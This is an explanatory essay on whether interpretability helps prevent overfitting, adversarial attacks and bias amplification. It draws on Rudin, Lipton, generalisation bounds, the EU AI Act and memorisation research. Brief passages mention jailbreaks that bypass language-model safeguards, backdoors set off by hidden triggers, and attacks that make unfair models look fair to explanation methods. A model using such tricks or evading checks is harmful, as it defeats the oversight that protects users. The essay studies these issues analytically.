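# Can interpretability prevent overfitting, adversarial manipulation and the amplification of bias in deployed models?

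## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. The word also refers to the methods for reaching that understanding. Developers choose a training procedure and examples, and the procedure sets the model's weights, the internal numbers of which a large language model has billions. They therefore know how the model learned without knowing what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

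Many people who build, regulate or study machine learning argue that interpretability makes models safer to use. They reason that staff who can inspect a model can monitor and correct it more easily, which should make it less prone to overfitting, manipulation by attackers and amplifying bias. *Importance of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, makes a stronger claim, that people can debug and audit a model only when they can interpret it. Taken literally, that is false, since an auditor can compare how often a lender's model rejects men and women without examining how the model works. The weaker claim that inspection helps is more plausible and harder to test.

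### Three harms

Overfitting means fitting accidental details of the training data, so that the model performs worse on new data. Suppose a café fits a model to a year of till receipts, and the model predicts a rush every 9 March because a coach party stopped there on that date. The usual check, which doesn't require looking inside the model, is to keep some days out of the training data and measure the error on them. If that error is much larger than the error on the training data, the model has fitted noise.

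Testing on held-out data also fails to detect shortcuts. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but has no real connection with the task. *Importance of Interpretability* gives the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, because snow separates the two animals in the training photographs. If the developers hold back a random tenth of those photographs, the classifier does well on them because they have the same snow. Let $P$ be the source of the photographs, $Q$ the situations in which the model will be used, and $\text{err}$ the rate of mistakes. Held-out data estimates $\text{err}_P$. A model that relies on a shortcut has a small $\text{err}_P$ and a large $\text{err}_Q$, and no amount of further data from $P$ will reveal the large $\text{err}_Q$.

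*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the story of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

The claim that "interpretability prevents overfitting" combines two claims with different prospects. For overfitting to noise, inspection competes with testing on held-out data, which is easy and already works. That test doesn't detect shortcuts, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. A tester who can't see inside the model would have to think of trying a photo of a husky in snow, and inspection might suggest that idea.

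An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err. Lipton mentions image classifiers that mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to see, and he points out that this is not overfitting in the classical sense, since the same classifiers do well on ordinary held-out pictures. People can also manipulate credit scores. An applicant can improve the ratio of debt to available credit by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, without becoming any more able to repay. The scoring company FICO builds its models with logistic regression, a weighted sum of features turned into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason, but people still game those models. Language models face a similar attack called a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safeguards.

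Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs show a larger disparity between groups than its training data. For example, a model translating "the doctor" from English into Spanish has to choose a gender. If 70% of the doctors in its training text were men and it wrote "el doctor" every time, the share of men would rise from 70% to 100%. A related problem is the feedback loop, where a model's decisions shape the data people later use to train or judge it. When a crime forecast sends more officers to one neighbourhood, they record more offences there, and those records feed the next forecast.

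### Three families of method

A readable model is one simple enough for a person to understand directly, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how an algorithm can search for one. Given $n$ training cases and a family $\mathcal{F}$ of rule-based models, the algorithm looks for the model $f$ that minimises

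$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where size counts, for instance, the rules in a list. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard in the worst case, though Rudin reports that an algorithm called CORELS solved one such problem on criminal records from Florida in under a minute.

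A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single input. SHAP, the main alternative, averages each feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. For images, a saliency map marks the pixels that would most affect the output if changed.

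In the remaining family, usually called mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the network itself. They record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers then try to label these features. Some also trace circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

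These methods need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Interpretability and black-box testing overlap, because some methods that people call interpretability, such as LIME, use only inputs and outputs and are, strictly, ways of organising a black-box test.

### From inspection to prevention

Inspection can stop the wolf classifier from doing harm only if someone examines the model, notices a fault, identifies snow as the cause, repairs the model, confirms the repair, and keeps monitoring it after release. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

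Inspecting a model is useful only if the inspector has access and time, and if what they see accurately reflects what the model computes. In Rudin's example of an unfaithful explanation, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation method could reproduce the predictions almost perfectly with a rule based on race, even though the model never used race.

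An experimenter can test whether inspectors notice faults by giving them models with known, planted flaws alongside clean ones, as recent auditing experiments do, and counting both hits and false alarms. A picture of snow produced by people who already suspected snow is much weaker evidence. Identifying the cause of a fault requires a prediction that could fail, such as that covering the snow will change the label. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show how this can go wrong with the example of a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that switches on whenever the output is masculine might be responding to men or to doctors, and only a response to doctors would suggest bias. The training data can't distinguish these explanations, so the researcher needs to test sentences about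 female doctors and male nurses.

A repair should reduce errors on huskies in snow without adding errors elsewhere, and do so better than the obvious alternative of collecting more photographs and retraining. The evidence that it worked must come from something other than the explanation that guided it. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that a deliberate attack can lower the importance score of a sensitive feature such as gender while making the model's decisions more unfair, so someone who checked only the score would wrongly record a success. Monitoring after release needs detection rates at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on inputs that the monitor's builders never saw. If attackers are a concern, those inputs must come from people trying to evade the monitor.

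If each of the six steps succeeded four times in five, given that the previous ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about a quarter of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). This is only a rough estimate, because a company can skip steps. It may notice a fault, fail to explain it and not release the model, or it may fix the fault by retraining on broader data without diagnosing it. Still, good evidence that people notice faults leaves mostly open whether interpretability prevents them in deployed models.

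### The comparison with testing from outside

Anyone who can read a model's internals can also run it on test inputs, so an investigator with unlimited time could never do worse with white-box access than with black-box access. Because effort is always limited, an informative experiment gives two teams the same flawed model and the same hours and computing budget, and shows the internals to only one team. Without that comparison, a white-box team's finding a flaw in forty hours is little evidence that the internals helped, since outside testing might have found the same flaw in that time.

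Black-box testing, which needs no access to a model's internals, has a respectable record of finding shortcuts. Lee and colleagues discuss an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers showed models only one sentence of each pair, and the models often still gave the right answer, so they could not have been comparing the two. Lee and colleagues describe this as a slow, manual search that good interpretability methods might replace. Perhaps they could, but for now the example is a success for black-box testing.

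Inspecting a model's internals is most promising where a tester cannot guess which inputs to try. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, so a tester who never types the trigger will never see it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask rhetorically whether anyone could audit for backdoors through black-box testing alone, but an experiment can answer that question.

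Philosophers of medicine have a related dispute. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity in a medical model matters insofar as it threatens efforts to ensure that the model generalises and that clinician and machine make good decisions together. He contrasts explanation methods with two alternatives, models that are interpretable by design and reliabilism, which is roughly the view that a well-established record of performance justifies relying on a model even if no one understands it.

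### Rudin, Lipton and Krishnan

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with separate explanations. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be the model itself, she argues, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads in 10% of cases. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset made a difference of at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

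Her best-known comparison is between a CORELS rule list and COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The rule list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. More inputs also create more chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

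The comparison supports Rudin's view less than it seems to, because by her own account COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so the case is mainly about secrecy. Better evidence for her view is the other work she cites, in which standard and readable methods predict rearrest about equally well. She also says that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in a readable model, which is plausible, but she offers no measurement. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features. She claims that image models can have some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, but nobody has a three-rule model that can replace a language model.

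Rudin's policy proposal is easier to assess. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists or, more mildly, requiring sellers of black boxes to report how well readable methods perform. Either rule would at least force someone to compare the two kinds of model.

Lipton doubts that "interpretable" has a single meaning. It might mean that a person can step through a model's whole calculation, understand each part separately, or prove something about the training algorithm, and a model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of engineered features fails the first two. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Lipton advises that any claim about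 interpretability should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state an objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. He also observes that people ask for interpretability when a score on test data doesn't measure what they care about. Test scores can miss shortcuts, manipulation and bias in this way, which is why the three turn up together in this debate.

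The philosopher Maya Krishnan agrees in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the term lacks a precise meaning, and adds that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they can reach that end another way, requiring interpretability only narrows their choice of solutions. She seems plainly right about overfitting to noise, because testing on held-out data can detect it. For the other harms, her argument shifts the burden of proof to those who want models inspected.

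Interpretability researchers have recently accepted much of that burden. Orgad and colleagues propose to judge their field by the actions it enables, counting only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. They ask that a method beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings, and leave a model's other capabilities intact. They say much current work falls short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can serve as a form of evaluation that repairs known faults, detects bad reasoning behind good outputs and predicts failures, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say many current methods do not meet that standard. Both are position papers, and they share two authors,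 Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The survey led by Barez leaves it unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### The case of fairness

The most thorough check on such claims concerns bias. Deck and colleagues narrowed 1,003 records to 122 articles, followed citations to reach 175, and sorted the articles' claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. One is the blanket claim that explanations make systems fair. Three cover successive steps: explanations help people report unfairness, analyse its sources and mitigate it. The other three concern people's own judgements and feelings about fairness, and their ability to adjust a model accordingly. Deck and colleagues found the literature optimistic and many of its claims vague, without a stated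 moral basis, or out of line with what the methods can do.

Their most damaging criticism is that many articles treat a low attribution score for a sensitive feature as a sign of fairness. Suppose a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcode, which tracks ethnicity. Ethnicity then scores zero, but approval rates can still differ widely between ethnic groups. Conversely, if two groups differ in their average credit scores, a lender who wants equal approval rates may have to use group membership, which will then have a high attribution score. So a low attribution score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups in the statistical sense.

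The same mistake can also affect attempts to repair a model. Some methods delete a sensitive feature once an explanation shows that the model relies on it. But the same test score may predict college success differently in different groups, for instance because richer students can afford to retake the test. A model without the sensitive feature will then tend to apply the majority's pattern to everyone, so deleting the feature may increase the bias.

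Deck and colleagues also record a dispute over whether auditors need explanations at all. Counting outcomes is enough for a regulator who cares about outcomes, and a misleading explanation could make the audit worse, but the counts are not enough for a regulator who cares about the process behind the decision. The survey covers claims, mostly about methods such as LIME and SHAP, found in a search that ended in September 2022, so it cannot show how much any method helps. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a newer survey, is no more favorable to post-hoc methods, reporting that with only black-box access they cannot reliably certify that the model they approximate is fair.

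### Separate duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires transparency separately from accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, rather than treating it as a route to them. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity among the Act's distinct requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life.

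*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. For robustness, it suggests technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule may not cover a lender that trains a new model each year on the previous year's approvals, although that creates much the same feedback loop.

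These duties are not yet binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Article 13 is in the same group of duties and follows the same timetable.

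## Theory and small models: whether readable models overfit less

The AI Act separates transparency from accuracy, and the mathematics of overfitting gives some support for this. The usual argument that readable models overfit less relies on a theorem about the number of models a developer could have ended up with. Readable models often come from small families of possible models, so they often benefit from the theorem, but unreadable models from small families benefit equally.

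### The bound

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that a training procedure could return, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of models in it. The developer has to fix this class before seeing the data. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, which must come independently from the source $P$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\left|\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h) - \text{err}_P(h)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

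Here $\text{err}_{\text{train}}$ is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, $\text{err}_P$ is its error rate on new cases from the same source, and $\delta$ is the chance that the training data are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with a single model that the developer picks in advance. Its training error behaves like the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, that share differs from the coin's true probability of heads by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ models to choose from, the probability that at least one model's training error is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\mathcal{H}| \cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

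Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans and 30 yes/no facts about each borrower. It wants a scorecard that uses five of the facts, gives each an integer weight from −5 to 5, and approves anyone whose total passes a fixed threshold. There are 142,506 ways to choose the facts and $11^5 = 161{,}051$ ways to weight them, which makes about 23 billion scorecards. The natural logarithm of 23 billion is only about 23.9, so with $\delta = 0.05$, the training error and the true error differ by at most 3.7 percentage points.

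In a decision tree of depth 10, each case passes through up to ten yes/no questions in turn. The tree has 1,023 positions for a question, each with 30 possible questions, and 1,024 end points, or leaves, each labelled approve or reject. That allows up to $30^{1023} \times 2^{1024}$ trees, which raises the bound to 46 points.

| Class of models | Logarithm of its size | Largest gap, in percentage points |
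|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed in advance | 0 | 1.4 |
| Five-fact scorecards | 23.9 | 3.7 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 29.4 | 4.1 |
| Trees of depth 5 | 128 | 8.1 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 4,189 | 46 |

These figures are ceilings. A depth-10 tree might generalise well, but the theorem gives almost no assurance that it will.

The scorecard's guarantee comes from the size of its class, and the proof doesn't require anyone to understand the models. If the lender generated 23 billion random neural networks before looking at its loans and then kept the one with the lowest training error, the same 3.7-point guarantee would hold. That network would probably predict badly, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the gap between training error and error on new loans.

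Held-out data gives a better guarantee. If the lender tests a model on loans that played no part in choosing it, the bound applies to a class containing only that model. With 2,000 such loans, the test error is within 3.0 points of the true error, however large or hard to read the model is. Setting aside 2,000 loans can therefore give the lender a tighter guarantee for an unreadable network than the bound gives for a scorecard trained on all 10,000. Neither guarantee covers shortcuts, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them.

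### Trees that people can read and that still overfit

A loan officer can follow any single decision of a depth-10 tree, because it depends on at most ten answers. But a full tree of that depth has 1,024 leaves, so 10,000 training loans average fewer than ten per leaf. Suppose repayment were a coin toss that none of the 30 facts predicted, and each leaf held ten past loans. Each leaf would predict the more common outcome among its loans. In ten tosses, the more common outcome occurs about 6.2 times on average, so the tree would be right on about 62% of the training loans and 50% of new ones. A real tree-growing algorithm would widen the gap, because it picks the questions that best separate past outcomes.

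Each rule in such a tree would be clear, and some would sound sensible. If the software displays the counts, an officer might notice that a rule is based on six loans, but a computer can check the sample size without anyone reading the rule.

### Networks that should overfit and often don't

A large neural network can have more parameters than training examples and enough capacity to fit random labels perfectly. The counting argument alone gives no useful guarantee that such a network will work well on new data, yet many do.

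When developers enlarge a network, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, report it for image classifiers trained with some wrong labels and for machine translation. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the original version of that post, reports that this error peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its training set. Near that point, adding training data can make a model worse.

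Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is special to neural networks. Up to the peak in test error, bigger models fit the training data better, including more of its noise. Past the peak, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. As the model grows, simpler solutions make up a larger share of these settings, and training tends to find one of them. Wilson reproduces double descent with a linear model that has many weakly informative features. He also fits a 150th-degree polynomial with larger penalties on higher-power terms. It stays close to a simple curve when the data are simple, but it can also fit pure noise exactly.

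He then shows that an old variant of the bound covers these cases. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each model $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{err}_P(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Equal weights give the earlier result, apart from a factor of 2 inside a logarithm. A more useful choice gives higher weight to models with shorter descriptions. If the compressed file for a model takes $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. The bound then depends on the description length of the model that training returned, not on the size of the whole class.

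Description length comes closest to a real link between readability and overfitting. Readable models tend to have short descriptions, and models with short descriptions have good generalization guarantees. Someone who knows the format can specify one of the lender's scorecards in 35 bits, while a full depth-10 tree takes about 6,000. But a short description doesn't make a model readable. Wilson reports that larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, and nobody can read the compressed files.

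The variant also requires small files. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the file can be no larger than about 270 bits, or 34 bytes, if the added term is to stay below 10 points. With a million examples, the limit rises to about 3.6 kilobytes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Wilson cites a guarantee that a network with millions of parameters errs at most 16.6% of the time. This is a strong guarantee to get from training data, but the collection's 10,000 test images would give a fixed model's error to within 1.4 points.

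Double descent may matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure for such models. Techniques such as stopping training early tend to remove it, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. This criticism doesn't support the view that large models overfit because they are large, since those studies generally don't find the rise in error that is part of double descent.

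### Why a simple model may be available anyway

Rudin's claim that readable models are seldom less accurate on tables of meaningful features has some theory behind it, part of it her own. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the set of models that do almost as well as the best one. They call it the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. For a tolerance $\theta$, it contains every model $f$ in the class with

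$$\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f) \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{train}}(\hat{f}) + \theta,$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error. (Their definition allows other measures of loss as well.)

Semenova and colleagues argue that if the set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones. For example, if 1% of 100,000 models are good and the simple models are a random sample of 526, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about 99.5%. They admit that real simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, but hope that they are spread widely enough among the complex ones for the same reasoning to work.

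Their first theorem assumes that some simple model has a true error within $\gamma$ of the best complex model's. Let $\mathcal{H}_1$ be the simple class, $\hat{f}_1$ the member of it with the lowest training error, and $f_2^*$ the best model in a complex class that contains $\mathcal{H}_1$. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}_P(f_2^*) - \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln|\mathcal{H}_1| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{train}}(\hat{f}_1) \;\le\; \text{err}_P(f_2^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

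The term on the left comes from the earlier bound and includes the size of the simple class. For the lender, with $\gamma$ at one percentage point, the best scorecard's training error would lie between 3.7 points below and 2.2 points above the true error of the best complex model. The scorecard's true error could exceed its training error by up to 3.7 points, so it would be at most about 6 points above that of the best complex model, with probability at least 90%.

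Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns true errors, which can't be observed. Semenova and colleagues therefore prove another result about training errors. It requires that each good complex model have a simple model close to it, and that the loss be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. They concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice.

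They also ran experiments on 38 public datasets, mostly small tables, with five common algorithms that ranged from logistic regression to random forests (combinations of many decision trees). To estimate the share of good models, they sampled 250,000 depth-7 trees for each split of the data and counted a tree as good if its training error was within 5 points of the lowest that any algorithm achieved. Even the "large" shares were tiny, around $10^{-37}$%. Where the share was large by this standard, all five algorithms performed within about 5 points of each other, and each one's training and test results differed by no more than about the same amount. In some other datasets, the algorithms also performed similarly and generalised well even though the share was small.

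*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from this work: if several different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model may do so too. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it only suggests that looking for a simple model is worthwhile. The five-point tolerance is also generous, since a lender that replaced a model with 10% error with a readable one with 15% error would make 50% more mistakes. The experiments used depth-7 trees to represent all complex models, and Semenova and colleagues warn that these trees may not be suitable substitutes on other kinds of data, such as images.

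### Overfitting by hand

An analyst can edit a readable model, and the edits can themselves overfit. Suppose she writes down a scorecard before seeing any loans. With 500 loans to test it on, the measured error is within 6.1 points of the true error. Now suppose she makes 20 yes/no decisions in response to the results, such as whether to drop a fact or raise a weight. She could have ended with any of $2^{20}$ scorecards, about a million, although she sees only a few of them. The guarantee for her final scorecard weakens to 13.2 points.

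Held-out data doesn't help if she uses it to guide the edits. If 20 candidate models are each wrong 20% of the time, with independent errors, and she tests them all on the same 400 held-out loans, the best of them will appear to be wrong about 16% of the time on average. She needs fresh data for the final test, and can use it only once. Semenova and colleagues touch on this problem when they relate Rashomon sets to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They suggest that an analyst could use the set to see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

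Reading a model lets people apply knowledge from outside the data, which the counting leaves out. A café owner who sees a rule that predicts a rush every 9 March can remember that a coach party once came on that date and delete the rule. She can also invent a story for a rule that fits noise and keep it. Only new data can show whether she was right to delete or keep a rule.

### Signs of memorisation inside a network

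Even if a network is too large to read, its internals might show whether it has memorised its training data. The early evidence comes from very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned modular addition. This is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such networks first get the training sums right and the test sums wrong. After a long plateau, their test performance improves sharply, a change researchers call grokking.

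Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm the trained networks used. The networks turn each number into a rotation and add the rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could measure how much of the mechanism was present at each stage of training. It grew gradually during the plateau, while test results were still poor, and the network removed its memorised answers afterwards.

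Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures. They also cite an explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. This explanation correctly predicted that a network which had generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on too little data. However, researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, and someone training a new kind of network doesn't yet have that mechanism. Test data had also already exposed the overfitting, since the test loss stayed high throughout the plateau. The internal measure's advantage was that it showed improvement was under way during that period.

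Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained toy networks on limited amounts of data. Earlier work had found that such networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns. With little data, the networks stored individual training examples this way instead of features. With more data they stored features and generalised, and double descent appeared in between. The results show clearly what overfitting can look like inside a network, but Anthropic called the investigation very preliminary, and the results seem sensitive to training settings. A follow-up post, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, replicated some of them.

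More recent work studies real language models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. For a single memorised example, changes in some directions raise the loss steeply. Those directions differ from one example to the next, so they look flat when averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

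The method applies this to individual weight matrices, the grids of numbers that make up a network's layers. For a matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues collect the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ at its output, which measure how the loss responds to changes there. They approximate the average curvature from two matrices of averages, $\mathbf{A} = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $\mathbf{G} = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Let $v_j$ be an eigenvector of $\mathbf{A}$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ an eigenvector of $\mathbf{G}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Each pair $(u_i, v_j)$ defines one component of $W$, with curvature of about $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They keep enough of the highest-curvature components to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

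The edit was tested on an image classifier that had learned random labels for 10% of its training pictures. The classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of those pictures before the edit and 3.5% afterwards. Accuracy on separate validation pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so an edit guided by the classifier's internals did reduce overfitting here. The same kind of classifier trained on correct labels reached 77.2%, so cleaning the labels would have helped more, where that was possible.

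Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 48 exactly. On passages it had memorised, the edit cut exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, recitation fell to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for a competing method that trains on examples of what to forget. A cruder edit that doesn't use curvature did almost as well, with 17.5%.

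The language model also became worse on held-out text, where its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose from 19.0 to 22.8. It kept nearly all its ability on logic problems but only 66–74% of its score on arithmetic and 74–86% on factual questions without a source to consult. In one example, the edited model reasoned correctly about three flocks of sheep but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or whether the flat directions are also used for precise calculation. In either case, removing what looked like memorisation made the model worse on new data, so memorisation in a language model isn't the same as overfitting.

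Merullo and colleagues present the method as needing no labelled examples of memorised text, but they used such examples to choose which layers to edit. They also expect that memorised text could resurface after further training.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related measure to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The measure, loss curvature, tracks how sharply the loss changes with the input image and can indicate memorisation without generating samples. The transition to memorising shows up when the curvature on validation images separates from the curvature on training images, so the method needs held-out data. The curvature also peaks, but only once memorisation is already high, and the measure can't show how often the model copies a particular image.

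None of these measures has beaten held-out data at detecting overfitting. Test loss had already revealed the problem in the grokking networks, and Merullo and colleagues needed validation pictures to show that their edit of the image classifier had worked. The case for internal measures is stronger where held-out error does not reveal the problem, for example when a model predicts new text well but also recites private or copyrighted passages. Even then, someone who has the training text can test for recitation without examining the model's internals, by giving the model the start of a passage and checking how it continues. Merullo and colleagues first found their memorised passages this way.

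## Theory and small models: whether readable models are harder to attack

Adversarial inputs can fool a model that does well on held-out data, even if the model is readable. A short calculation on one of the simplest readable models shows this.

### Fooling a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to a constant. The total is the log-odds $s$ that the answer is yes, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns it into a probability. Suppose an attacker can change every input by at most $\varepsilon$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each input with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to each input with a negative weight. The score then falls by

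$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose the classifier decides whether a picture of 28 by 28 pixels shows the digit 3. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.1. A person would hardly notice a change of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in each pixel, but it can lower the score by $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92$, provided no pixel is already at the end of the scale. If the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a 3 was 88% (a log-odds of 2), it falls to 13% (a log-odds of −1.92).

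Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Researchers had previously attributed the weakness to the non-linear behaviour of neural networks, but the calculation shows that a linear model with enough inputs has it too.

A lender's scorecard with five inputs, each with a weight of 1, behaves very differently:

| Change | Shift with 784 inputs of weight 0.1 | Shift with 5 inputs of weight 1 |
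|---|---|---|
| Every input by 0.05 | 3.92 | 0.25 |
| Three inputs by 1 | 0.3 | 3 |

Tiny changes to every input barely affect the scorecard's estimate. But an applicant who can change three answers from no to yes raises their estimated chance of repaying from 27% to 88% (log-odds from −1 to 2).

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes the linear account. In a larger image, the attacker's changes add up to more, but so do the contributions of the original pixels, so the ratio stays the same. Enlarging images of digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels gave the model more than 50 times as many pixels but did not make the attacks any harder to see.

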